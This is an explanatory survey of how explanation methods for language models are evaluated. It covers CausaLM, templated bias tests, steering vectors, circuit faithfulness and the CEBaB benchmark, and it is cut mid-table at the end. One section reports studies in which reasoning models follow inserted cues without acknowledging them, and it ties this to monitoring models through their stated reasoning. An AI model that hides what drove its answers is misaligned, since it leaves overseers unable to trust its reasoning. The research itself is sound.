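Researchers use templates and fixed word lists to make synthetic counterfactuals in bulk. A program can swap "rude" for "charming" in thousands of reviews within seconds, but some of the results won't make sense. Templates avoid this problem because a program can fill in "[name] feels excited" with Sara or Dan, and the sentence is grammatical either way. *CausaLM* used such synthetic texts to check an explanation method, and Abraham and colleagues criticised it for doing so.

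### How CausaLM estimates an effect

CausaLM is a method for explaining classifiers built on BERT, an early language model that turns a text into lists of numbers. In 2020, Feder and colleagues considered text generators too weak to write realistic counterfactuals, so CausaLM changes the numbers instead of the text.

CausaLM's running example is measuring how much the adjectives in a political article affect a sentiment classifier's output. Writers choose harsher adjectives for politicians they dislike, so comparing articles with different adjectives also means comparing articles about different politicians. CausaLM's method is designed to remove information about the adjectives from BERT while keeping information about the politician.

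To do this, Feder and colleagues continue BERT's training with two extra tasks. One is to guess whether a hidden word is an adjective, and the other is to predict the politician's political orientation. The training minimises

L = L_BERT + L_politician − λ · L_adjective

where each L is the error on a task, L_BERT covers BERT's usual training tasks, and λ sets the weight of the forgetting. Because of the minus sign, training changes BERT so that adjectives become harder to detect. In their experiments, a classifier that tried to detect adjectives or gender from the altered numbers did only slightly better than chance.

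They then train one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered BERT, and run both on every test text. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities. If one classifier outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The estimated effect is the average of these sums over all texts.

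### Swapped names and deleted adjectives

To check these estimates, Feder and colleagues needed texts with known counterparts. They started from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018 to look for gender and racial bias in systems that detect emotions. It contains 8,640 short English sentences made from eleven templates. The names come from lists of male and female, African American and European names, and the emotion words from lists for anger, sadness, fear and joy.

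A classifier trained on such short sentences could memorise which emotion word goes with which label, so Feder and colleagues added places, times and family members, along with filler sentences that give the classifier other clues to learn from. The enriched corpus has 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. For each sentence, a program makes one counterfactual for gender and one for race. In "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterfactual changes "Sara" to "Dan" and "she" to "he", while the race counterfactual changes "Sara" to "Nia". The program picks the new name at random from the appropriate list.

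The counterfactuals for adjectives were made from real product and film reviews by deleting every word that an automatic tagger marked as an adjective. For example, "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table".

The reference is again a sum of absolute differences, this time between the original classifier's outputs for a text and for its edited copy. Feder and colleagues repeated the experiments with training data in which the concept correlated with the label, so that the classifier would rely more on the concept. The table shows the results for balanced data and for the strongest correlation. CONEXP is the correlational baseline from the experiments with coloured bars.

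| Concept | Training data | Reference | CausaLM | CONEXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 |
| Adjectives | Strongly correlated | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Gender | Strongly correlated | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 |
| Race | Strongly correlated | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 |

CausaLM comes close to the reference for adjectives and correctly gives much larger effects for gender and race when the correlation is strong. The test can also expose a bad method. INLP, which removes a concept from a model's representations without protecting other concepts, estimated an effect of 0.591 for race in balanced data, where the reference is 0.014.

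CausaLM's estimate for that case, 0.046, is more than three times the reference. One likely reason is that two separately trained classifiers differ a little even when the concept has no influence, and these differences can't cancel out because they are measured as absolute values.

The comparison with CONEXP is not entirely fair, because CONEXP averages the outputs before taking the difference, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose deleting the adjectives lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.7 for a favourable review and raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 for an unfavourable one. Each review adds 0.4 to the reference, because the probabilities of both classes change by 0.2, but CONEXP could be 0 even without confounding. The gap between 0.397 and 0.01 therefore doesn't measure how misleading correlations are.

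The gender test has a different mismatch, because the reference compares a man with a woman, while CausaLM compares a text with a version without gender information. If a classifier outputs 0.60 for Dan, 0.50 for Sara and 0.55 without that information, swapping the name changes the output by 0.10, but removing the gender information changes it by only 0.05. Abraham and colleagues point out that CausaLM is suited only to estimating the effect of removing a concept. If removal should have half the effect of a swap, the correct answer for gender in balanced data would be about 0.043, and CausaLM's estimate of 0.125 would be nearly three times that.

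Feder and colleagues describe their templated sentences as "still synthetic and somewhat unrealistic". They hoped that deleting adjectives would leave the grammar intact, but accepted that it sometimes would not. Their results are also averages, which can hide large errors on individual texts.

### The Language Interpretability Tool

Abraham and colleagues made the same criticism of a toolkit from Google Research. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes this toolkit, which runs in a web browser and lets users explore a language model's behaviour. Users can look at heatmaps, edit a text and see the new prediction, or calculate accuracy for all or any part of a dataset.

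Automatic generators can produce variants of a text in several ways. One substitutes words from a list, such as "terrible" for "great". Another paraphrases the text by translating it into a different language and back. A third makes adversarial changes, and a fourth searches a collection for similar texts. Only word substitution targets a concept that the user chooses. The texts found by searching are real, but they may differ from the original in many ways.

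In one demonstration, Tenney and colleagues examined how a sentiment classifier handles negation. The classifier was right about all 56 test sentences that contained "not". For the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", a heatmap highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive. These edits show that the highlighted words affect the prediction, but Tenney and colleagues report no edit to a word that wasn't highlighted, such as "gangster", so we can't tell whether the highlighted words affect it more than the others.

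Another demonstration tested whether a model links pronouns to the right person in sentences about two people, such as a technician and a customer. For occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model correctly linked male pronouns to the worker 83% of the time, but female pronouns 37.5%.

Abraham and colleagues criticize the toolkit's causal metrics for missing individual examples. This is true of these percentages, which don't show which sentences the pronoun affects. It isn't true of the toolkit as a whole, because users can compare two versions of a sentence side by side and see the individual effect. The toolkit does lack a score that compares an explanation with such effects over many examples, but Tenney and colleagues built it to explore models, not to benchmark explanation methods.

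The complaint about synthetic counterfactuals is fairer, at least for the automatic generators. Users can also write their own edits, which may be as careful as those in CEBaB, but this is slow and the quality depends on the user.

### Concepts that no word list captures

Word swaps suit concepts that a few words express. Feder and colleagues could not build a reference for the topic of a review, because changing the topic means rewriting the whole text. They instead checked whether CausaLM's estimates looked plausible. For a topic typical of books, the estimated effect was 0.131 on book reviews and 0.034 on electronics reviews. A method that merely counted words about books might also pass this check.

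Even a named politician is hard to remove from an article, because a classifier could probably still work out whom the article is about after someone deleted the name, as Feder and colleagues note. They also distinguish the effect of deleting adjectives from the effect of the more abstract concept that adjectives only partly express. An explanation method could therefore do well on reviews with swapped words and still misjudge every complaint that has no word marking it as one, such as the one about asking three times for the bill.

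In 2022, Joshi and He found a related problem in training data that people had made by changing texts just enough to reverse the label. The edits covered too few of the features that matter, so a model trained on them can learn the edited features and neglect others that are equally valid. Their experiments concerned training, but an evaluation has the same gap if it tests only the edits that a list or a template allows.

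### What a swap changes besides the concept

A swap can also change more than intended. Replacing Sara with Dan to change gender also changes the name's spelling, length and frequency in the training data, along with anything else the model associates with the name, possibly including age or nationality. The difference in output combines the effects of all these changes with the effect of gender.

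In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from medical statistics. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. The model was about as sensitive to harmless rewording as to the gender swaps, which alone might have looked like evidence of gender bias.

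They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words, because the size of an edit affects how often answers change. For one Llama model and one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. They used this comparison to reanalyse MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions on which earlier researchers had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and all five concerned colourful language.

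Such a strict test might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues also asked the models whether the patient was male. Swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's, far more than paraphrasing did. They also found a real bias in biographies of professors and nurses. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in Qwen3-32B, but changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

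The biographies show that a gender swap can bias answers even if it changes only as many as paraphrasing does, because the swap pushes answers mostly in one direction, while paraphrases may push them in all directions. Yang and colleagues also warn that their medical datasets are small and that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which makes the comparison too demanding. When a result isn't significant, they could not distinguish the swap from a paraphrase, but gender may still have an effect.

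The CausaLM tests include no paraphrases, but the race swaps provide a rough substitute. In balanced data, replacing a name with one from the other racial group changed the output by 0.014, which includes any effect of simply having a different name. A gender swap changed it by 0.086, about six times as much, so a change of name alone probably explains little of the gender effect (though the gender swaps also changed pronouns). The 0.014 might have nothing to do with race. Replacing Sara with another name from the same list would have been an easy way to check.

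Using explicit racial labels instead of names causes different problems. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted words for six racial groups into templates, for example before "cartoonist" in a neutral definition of the job. On one set of templates, most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than on average across the groups.

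Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is a real bias against White people. American writers often leave race unstated when a person is White, so a phrase like "White cartoonist" is unusual in the training data. By their account, the template produces off-distribution inputs for White people but ordinary ones for other groups. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more work, but even the possibility makes it risky to assume that such a swap changes only race.

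### Rewording the templates

If a template measures the effect of gender, rewording the rest of the sentence should barely change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this with seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They wrote 40 variants, such as "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation" for "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]", and had language researchers check them. They then tested whether a sentiment classifier rated sentences about men or sentences about women as more likely to be positive.

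For 13 of the 40 variants, the conclusion differed from the one for the original template. In nine cases a significant advantage for men disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in one the advantage moved to women. Some of these differences may be small shifts across the significance threshold. 28 of the 40 variants still showed an advantage for men, so the direction was more stable than the count of 13 suggests.

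Other tasks were less stable. Seshadri and colleagues measured the share of positive traits that a fill-in-the-blank model associated more with men than with women. The share was 22% with the template "[person] is [trait]", 67% with "was" instead of "is", and 6% with "can be described as". On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, changing the template from active to passive reversed the sign of the measured bias, from −0.114 to 0.175. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), which appeared at about the same time, reports findings consistent with these and shows that such variation can affect how models rank on bias.

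Later work suggests that rewording often changes the size of a bias more than its direction. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared five equivalent wordings on eight language models. A model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Using three different wordings changed the outcome in 10.5% of cases on average, and asking the identical question three times changed it in 6.3%, so much of the instability in single items may be random.

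*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart sentences about two demographic groups lie in a model's internal representations. Replacing templates with more natural paraphrases roughly halved the separation, although the two groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable. For gender in one Qwen model, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The paraphrase filter rejected most candidates and left only 208 pairs, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

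A recent model can also give fairly consistent results across rewordings of a prompt. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated the intelligence of people in 500 places. It gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality under the original prompt and all but one of the rewordings. That rewording used place names and a reversed scale, and the correlation was −0.01.

These studies measured bias and did not score explanation methods, but their findings also matter for such scores. CausaLM's largest error for gender and race was 0.039. If rewording the templates changed the reference by more than that, the error would measure how well CausaLM fits one set of sentences and would be weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary text. Methods used only to rank concepts by their effects might be less affected.

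### Inserting a cue and reading the stated reasoning

Researchers now use a similar test on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They ask a question with and without an added cue, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours answer B. If the model answers B only when the cue is present, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. They are comparing the model's explanation with the cue's effect on that answer, so the test is causal and applies to single examples.

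Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They showed that cues such as a suggested answer could influence a model without appearing in its reasoning (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions using versions of the same six cues. Each cue pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the cue's answer in 10,276 cases and, on average, acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

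These rates depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a two-stage procedure that searches for keywords, then passes unclear cases to three other language models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
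| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The expected answer of an automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate under one procedure and the second lowest under the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model may well mention the professor politely and then give other reasons for the same answer.

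The wording of the cue matters too, as with templates. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cues in 74.8% of Young's cases, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Rates for many newer commercial models are hard to compare with these because the models show only a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic wrote that the stated reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, reflects its later behaviour well, but this is a general assessment, not a measure of how often the model acknowledges inserted cues.

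Some of the apparent failures may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found that harmless paraphrases changed 14.1% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to medical questions. If an irrelevant sentence changed its answers to Young's questions equally often, and the new answers were spread evenly over the three other options, about 4.7% of all answers would switch to the suggested option by accident. In Young's data, 41.2% of the model's answers switched to the suggested option, so roughly one switch in nine could have been accidental. For those switches, reasoning that didn't credit the cue would have been accurate. This is only an illustration, since the questions differ, but a control that adds an irrelevant sentence would show how often accidental switches occur.

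An inserted-cue test gives good evidence about the cue it inserts. If a model repeatedly follows a professor's suggestion but never mentions it in its written justification, its reasoning can leave out something that determined the answer, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Which text they read also matters, because by a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers.

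The rate at which a model acknowledges inserted cues doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts. An inserted cue is a single sentence that favours a particular answer, so a model can acknowledge it in a few words. Ordinary influences include the order of the facts, the tone of the question and partly memorised training examples, and there may be no short statement that acknowledges them. A model could acknowledge every inserted cue and still be wrong about these influences, or it could hide suspicious cues but reason faithfully about an ordinary arithmetic question.

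Results also vary with what the inserted cue suggests. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only wrong answers, like Young's, would miss such a difference. Young also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found frequent unfaithful reasoning without inserted hints, so the problem is not limited to artificial prompts, although how often it occurs without them is a separate question.

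*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes measures that need no inserted cue. Researchers record a model's answer when it can use both the prompt and its written reasoning, then block one or the other and compare the answers. If the answer depends on the prompt in ways that don't pass through the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete. Researchers can apply these measures to any question, but they need access to the model's internals, and blocking part of the input may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

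## Why an average effect says little about a single example

Suppose that adding praise for low prices to a review raises a classifier's output by 0.4 for half of the reviews and lowers it by 0.4 for the other half. This could happen if the classifier treats low prices as a good sign for cafés and a bad sign for expensive restaurants. The average effect is 0. An explanation method that predicts an effect of 0 for every review matches this average but is wrong by 0.4 on every review.

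Better counterfactuals would not solve this problem. Even if the edited reviews in the example were flawless, the method would still get a perfect score, because the evaluator compares two averages. Methods that give one answer for many inputs are common. A TCAV score describes a whole class, and CONEXP produces one estimate for each kind of change, whatever the text.

### The best constant answer

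How wrong a constant answer must be depends on how much the individual effects vary. Write t for the effect on one input, t̄ for the average effect, and m for the constant answer. The error on one input has two parts:

t − m = (t − t̄) + (t̄ − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the inputs also produces a cross term, but it is zero because the deviations t − t̄ average to zero. This leaves

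mean of (t − m)² = Var(t) + (t̄ − m)²

The second term is zero when m equals the average effect, so the average effect is the best constant answer by this measure. The variance stays the same whatever m is. In the price example it is 0.16, and its square root is the error of 0.4. In the three soup reviews, the effects were −2.0, −2.5 and 0.0 stars. Their variance is 1.17, so a method that outputs the correct average of −1.5 for every review has a typical error (the root of the mean squared error) of about 1.08 stars.

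If the three effects had been −1.4, −1.5 and −1.6, the same answer would have had a typical error of only 0.08 stars. The average is −1.5 in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which case applies. An average effect can explain a single prediction well only if the variance is small.

Researchers can check this by running the model on both versions of every input and calculating the variance directly.

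### Correct effects on the wrong inputs

A method whose answers vary from input to input can have exactly the right average and still do worse on individual inputs than a method that gives every input the same answer. For example, a method could produce all the correct individual effects but assign them to inputs at random. Its average would still be right, because shuffling numbers doesn't change their mean.

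To find the expected error, note that each input is equally likely to get any of the effects. The error is then the difference between two effects, t and t′, drawn independently from the same set:

E[(t − t′)²] = Var(t) + Var(t′) = 2 Var(t)

This is twice the error of the best constant, or slightly more if the method never assigns an effect to the right input. In the price example, the method is right for about half of the reviews and off by 0.8 for the rest, so the mean squared error is 0.32.

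For the soup reviews, the method might output 0.0 for the charming waiter, −2.0 for the music and −2.5 for the shouting waiter. The average is still −1.5, but the method assigns the largest effect to the diner with the shouting waiter, whose rating had nothing to do with the soup. Comparing the distribution of outputs with that of the true effects wouldn't expose the error either, because both contain the same numbers, so the evaluator has to compare them input by input.

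Real methods are rarely this bad, but the same arithmetic applies to partly informative ones. If a method's answers have the right mean and the right variance, and their correlation with the true effects is ρ, the mean squared error is

2 Var(t) (1 − ρ)

The method beats the best constant only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, its squared error is 1.4 times the variance, even though its answers contain some information about individual inputs. Moving each answer 70% of the way towards the average would reduce the error to 0.91 times the variance. A large squared error can therefore mean that a method exaggerates differences between inputs, so it helps to report the correlation as well.

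### What CausaLM's formulas leave untested

In the CausaLM experiments, Feder and colleagues reported a reference effect of 0.397 for adjectives and an estimate of 0.385. According to their printed formulas, each number is the size of the change in class probabilities, averaged over texts. CONEXP instead averages the changes first and then takes the size of the result, so opposite changes can cancel.

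The paper's formal definitions also average before taking the size, whereas its estimation formulas take the size first. The size of an average is never larger than the average of the sizes, so the estimates may be too large. All of this is based on the printed formulas, and the published code may differ.

Taking the size of each change before averaging ensures that an explanation that always outputs "no effect" would fail. But it discards the direction of each change, and averaging then discards which review each change belongs to. A method that reversed every true effect, shuffled the effects among the reviews, or output 0.397 for every review would match the reference value of 0.397 exactly. All three would be closer than CausaLM, which scored 0.385. CausaLM's score is evidence that it gets the overall size of the effect right, but doesn't show whether it is right about any particular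 review.

The confidence intervals give a little information about how much individual effects vary, because Feder and colleagues calculated them from the standard deviations of those effects. For adjectives in balanced data, the interval is 0.377 to 0.417 for the reference and 0.381 to 0.389 for CausaLM. If both intervals use the same number of texts and the same confidence level, the reference effects vary about five times as much as CausaLM's estimates.

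This limits how accurate the individual estimates can be. Even if they correlate perfectly with the reference, their typical error is at least the difference between the two standard deviations. The table gives this minimum as a multiple of the best constant's typical error. The figures are approximate because the intervals are rounded.

| Concept | Training data | Half-width, reference | Half-width, CausaLM | Smallest possible error (best constant = 1) |
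|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Adjectives | Strongly correlated | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.3 |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.004 | 0.015 | 2.8 |
| Gender | Strongly correlated | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.7 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.002 | 0.008 | 3.0 |
| Race | Strongly correlated | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.3 |

For adjectives in balanced data, CausaLM could improve on a constant estimate by at most about 20%. For gender and race in balanced data, its estimates vary so much more than the reference that a constant estimate would be far more accurate. The rows for strongly correlated data are consistent with CausaLM doing well on individual texts, but they don't show that it does.

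Abraham and colleagues later tested this on individual restaurant reviews, with a BERT classifier that predicts one of five ratings. CausaLM's average error was 0.86, compared with 0.82 for CONEXP, which ignores the text of the review, and 0.94 for random answers. The comparison puts CausaLM at some disadvantage because it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, but the result is what we would expect if CausaLM estimated the average effect well but was mostly wrong about individual reviews.

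### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

These calculations matter when a concept's effect differs noticeably between inputs, and research on steering vectors suggests that this is often the case in language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, more likely. It can also serve as an explanation, because it implies that its direction in the activations represents the behaviour.

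Researchers commonly start with multiple-choice questions that have one answer showing the behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the model's activations for each answer, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over all the questions to get a vector. To measure the vector's effect on a new question, they compare the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour with and without the vector applied. They measure this preference as the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

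Earlier work had mostly reported the average effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) instead measured the effect on each question, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They applied each vector at seven strengths, some of them negative, and calculated how steeply the preference rose with the strength. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. In some, the questions formed two clusters, one of which moved the wrong way.

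Part of this variation came from the answer's label. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter, A or B, labelled the answer showing the behaviour, so that the vector wouldn't simply represent a letter. Yet the models were easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. The average didn't show this bias because each letter labelled that answer equally often. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

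The average effects were fairly reproducible across models. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. An average can therefore replicate well across models and still poorly predict the effect of steering on a single question.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute steering vectors. They tested each on 36 datasets with the smaller Llama 2 chat model, using 500 questions for each combination. All seven had a positive average effect, but steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

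A vector whose effect is negative on 50% of examples may do nothing, because effects scattered closely around zero would also be negative half of the time. The clusters that Tan and colleagues found are stronger evidence that a vector can have opposite effects on different examples.

Vectors made from different prompts also had similar average effects, although their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. An evaluator who looked only at the average effect might conclude that two nearly perpendicular vectors represented the behaviour equally well.

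Braun and colleagues attribute some of the unreliability to computing the vector as an average of the differences for individual questions. If two of these differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), which matches neither. In their data, the vectors worked better, and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

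Both studies used multiple-choice questions and old models, so their percentages may not apply to open-ended answers from current models. Research on the problem continued in 2026, when *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* again looked for the causes of unreliable effects in the models' activations.

### Circuits that match on average

Averages raise a similar problem for circuits. A circuit is a part of a model that supposedly does most of the computation for a particular task. In the best-known example, Wang and colleagues (2023) identified a circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the correct name, "Mary".

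To test the circuit, they left it intact and replaced the activations in the rest of the model with averages from similar sentences with three different names. They then measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remained. On average, 87% did, which suggests that the circuit explains most of the behaviour. But the average could also be 87% if the circuit preserved 150% of the preference on half of the sentences and 24% on the rest.

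Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at a circuit's faithfulness scores for individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single sentences.

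The extreme scores probably exaggerate the problem. Each score is the circuit's preference between the two names divided by the full model's, so it becomes huge when the full model's preference is close to zero. If the preference is 0.01 in the full model and 2 in the circuit, the score is 20,000%. The spread in the middle half of the scores is better evidence, since a few extreme ratios can't produce it.

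Ratios also make the average depend on the order of calculation. Suppose the full model's preferences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.0 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The first method makes the circuit look almost right, though its preference is too weak on one sentence and twice as strong as the full model's on the other. Wang and colleagues averaged the preferences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages by calculating each sentence's percentage first.

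The scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first, as John does in the example, than when it came second. This could mean that the model handles the two kinds of sentence differently, in which case a single circuit for both would also be a kind of average.

Later work supports this possibility. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of another grammatical task in the small version of GPT-2. The circuits fell into two groups that depended on the sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups.

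Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging each connection's importance over many prompts. Suppose the prompts are split evenly between two templates. One connection has an importance of 1 for the first template and 0 for the second, and another connection has the reverse. Both average 0.5, so the circuit may include both, although the model uses only one of them on any given prompt. The circuit could then get a good faithfulness score even though it is wrong about every prompt.

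The differences can be subtler. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found distinct families of circuits for the task with John and Mary. Some components did almost exactly the same job whichever name came first, while others appeared in both circuits but worked differently.

Not every study finds so much variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, across six tasks and five models, circuits made of large components were highly consistent for most tasks. However, these circuits were not specific to the task, because removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but far less consistent. An average over prompts may therefore be a fair description of which large components a model uses but a poor one of what happens inside them.

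### When the average is the right answer

Average effects can still be useful. Goyal and colleagues, who defined the causal concept effect as an average, argue that explanations of a model's overall behaviour are more informative than those of single inputs for judging its robustness and deciding whether to deploy it. They recommend explanations of single inputs for investigating individual predictions.

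Averages are also easier to measure. If the measured effect on one review has random noise of 0.5 stars, the average over 400 reviews has noise of 0.025 stars. An evaluator may therefore have good evidence about the average effect but very poor evidence about the effect on any one review.

The choice depends on who is asking. Suppose an applicant's home town affects a lender's model the way low prices affected the classifier, raising the probability of approval by 0.4 for half of the applicants and lowering it by 0.4 for the other half.

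| Question | Quantity | Answer | What a perfect score leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the expected number of loans change? | Average effect | 0 | Whether anyone is affected |
| How much does the town matter to a typical decision? | Average size of the effects | 0.4 | Who gains and who loses |
| Did the town help or harm this applicant? | Individual effect | +0.4 or −0.4 | How common such effects are |

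The lender's finance department may need only the first answer. A regulator worried about discrimination needs at least the second, and a rejected applicant needs the third. It is a mistake to give the applicant the first answer in place of the third.

Abraham and colleagues distinguish similar questions in an appendix. Their "absolute" effect differs from the average size in the table because they average over examples before taking the absolute value. They take the absolute value so that the average effect of changing a concept from good to bad doesn't cancel the opposite average effect of changing it from bad to good. Opposite effects on different examples still cancel, so the absolute effect of the home town would be 0.

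### Reporting more than the mean

Even when an evaluator compares explanations with effects on each input, reporting only the mean error can hide how much the errors vary. A method that is wrong by 0.2 on every input has the same mean error as one that is exact on three quarters of the inputs and wrong by 0.8 on the rest. The first method's median and 90th-percentile errors are both 0.2, while the second's are 0 and 0.8. Someone looking for general patterns might prefer the second method, but someone using explanations to justify medical decisions might not accept its large errors.

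The mean error also needs a baseline. One option is to divide the mean squared error by Var(t) and subtract the result from 1. A perfect method then scores 1, predicting the average effect for every input scores 0, and the method that shuffles the correct effects scores about −1. A complicated method that scores 0 or below is therefore no better than predicting the average. The score becomes unstable when the variance is close to zero, but the average is then already a good explanation of each input.

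Splitting the examples into subgroups can show where the errors come from. The variance of the effects equals the variance between the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. In the price example, the average is +0.4 for cafés and −0.4 for expensive restaurants, and each average equals the effect for every review in its group, so no variance remains within the groups. Real groups are rarely this uniform, and someone has to think of them first. Searching many possible groups will also turn up some differences by chance, so it is safer to confirm them on new data.

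Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average case. But the single worst score can be misleading, as the enormous percentages for the GPT-2 circuit show, and one badly edited text could also distort it. A high percentile of the errors is more stable. Reading the worst examples can help separate failures of the explanation from faults in the test. For effects that can go in either direction, the share of inputs with the wrong sign is also useful, preferably ignoring changes below a minimum size.

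Some of the apparent variation between inputs will be noise in the measured effects that serve as the reference. Harmless paraphrases can change a model's answers, so the measured effect of an edit depends partly on its wording, and even a perfect explanation would seem to have errors. Evaluators can estimate this noise by editing each input twice, independently, to make the same change to the same concept. If the wording adds independent noise to each measured effect, half the mean squared difference between the two effects estimates the noise variance. Subtracting it from the total variance of the measured effects gives an estimate of how much the effects really differ between inputs.

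## Testing example by example with human-written counterfactuals

An evaluator who wants to check an explanation on individual inputs needs a counterfactual for each one. Abraham and colleagues paid people to write them by editing restaurant reviews. Their benchmark, CEBaB, starts with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable, and the edited versions bring the total to 15,089 texts.

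### Writing and checking the edits

A worker received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, and had to change that aspect while keeping everything else the same. The four aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise. The goal was to make the review praise the aspect, criticize it, or give no opinion about it, which makes its label "unknown".

Five workers then labelled each text for every aspect, and five workers gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The majority label, chosen by at least three of the five workers, matched the goal for 99% of the aspect-level edits, and 88% of the texts had a majority star rating. In one case, a worker changed "average" food to "above average" in a review that also complained of terrible service, and the rating rose from two stars to three.

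Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original review and differ in the label of only one aspect. Neither has to be the original. For example, the version of the lobster review with terrible lobster forms a pair with the version that doesn't mention lobster. CEBaB has 9,768 pairs, and just over a third differ in the food label.

Abraham and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a review's star rating. They used 1,755 training texts, no two from the same original review, because a classifier that saw two versions of a review might simply learn the effect of the edit. They also kept all versions of the test reviews out of the training data.

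The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, first in people's ratings and then in the predictions of a BERT classifier.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
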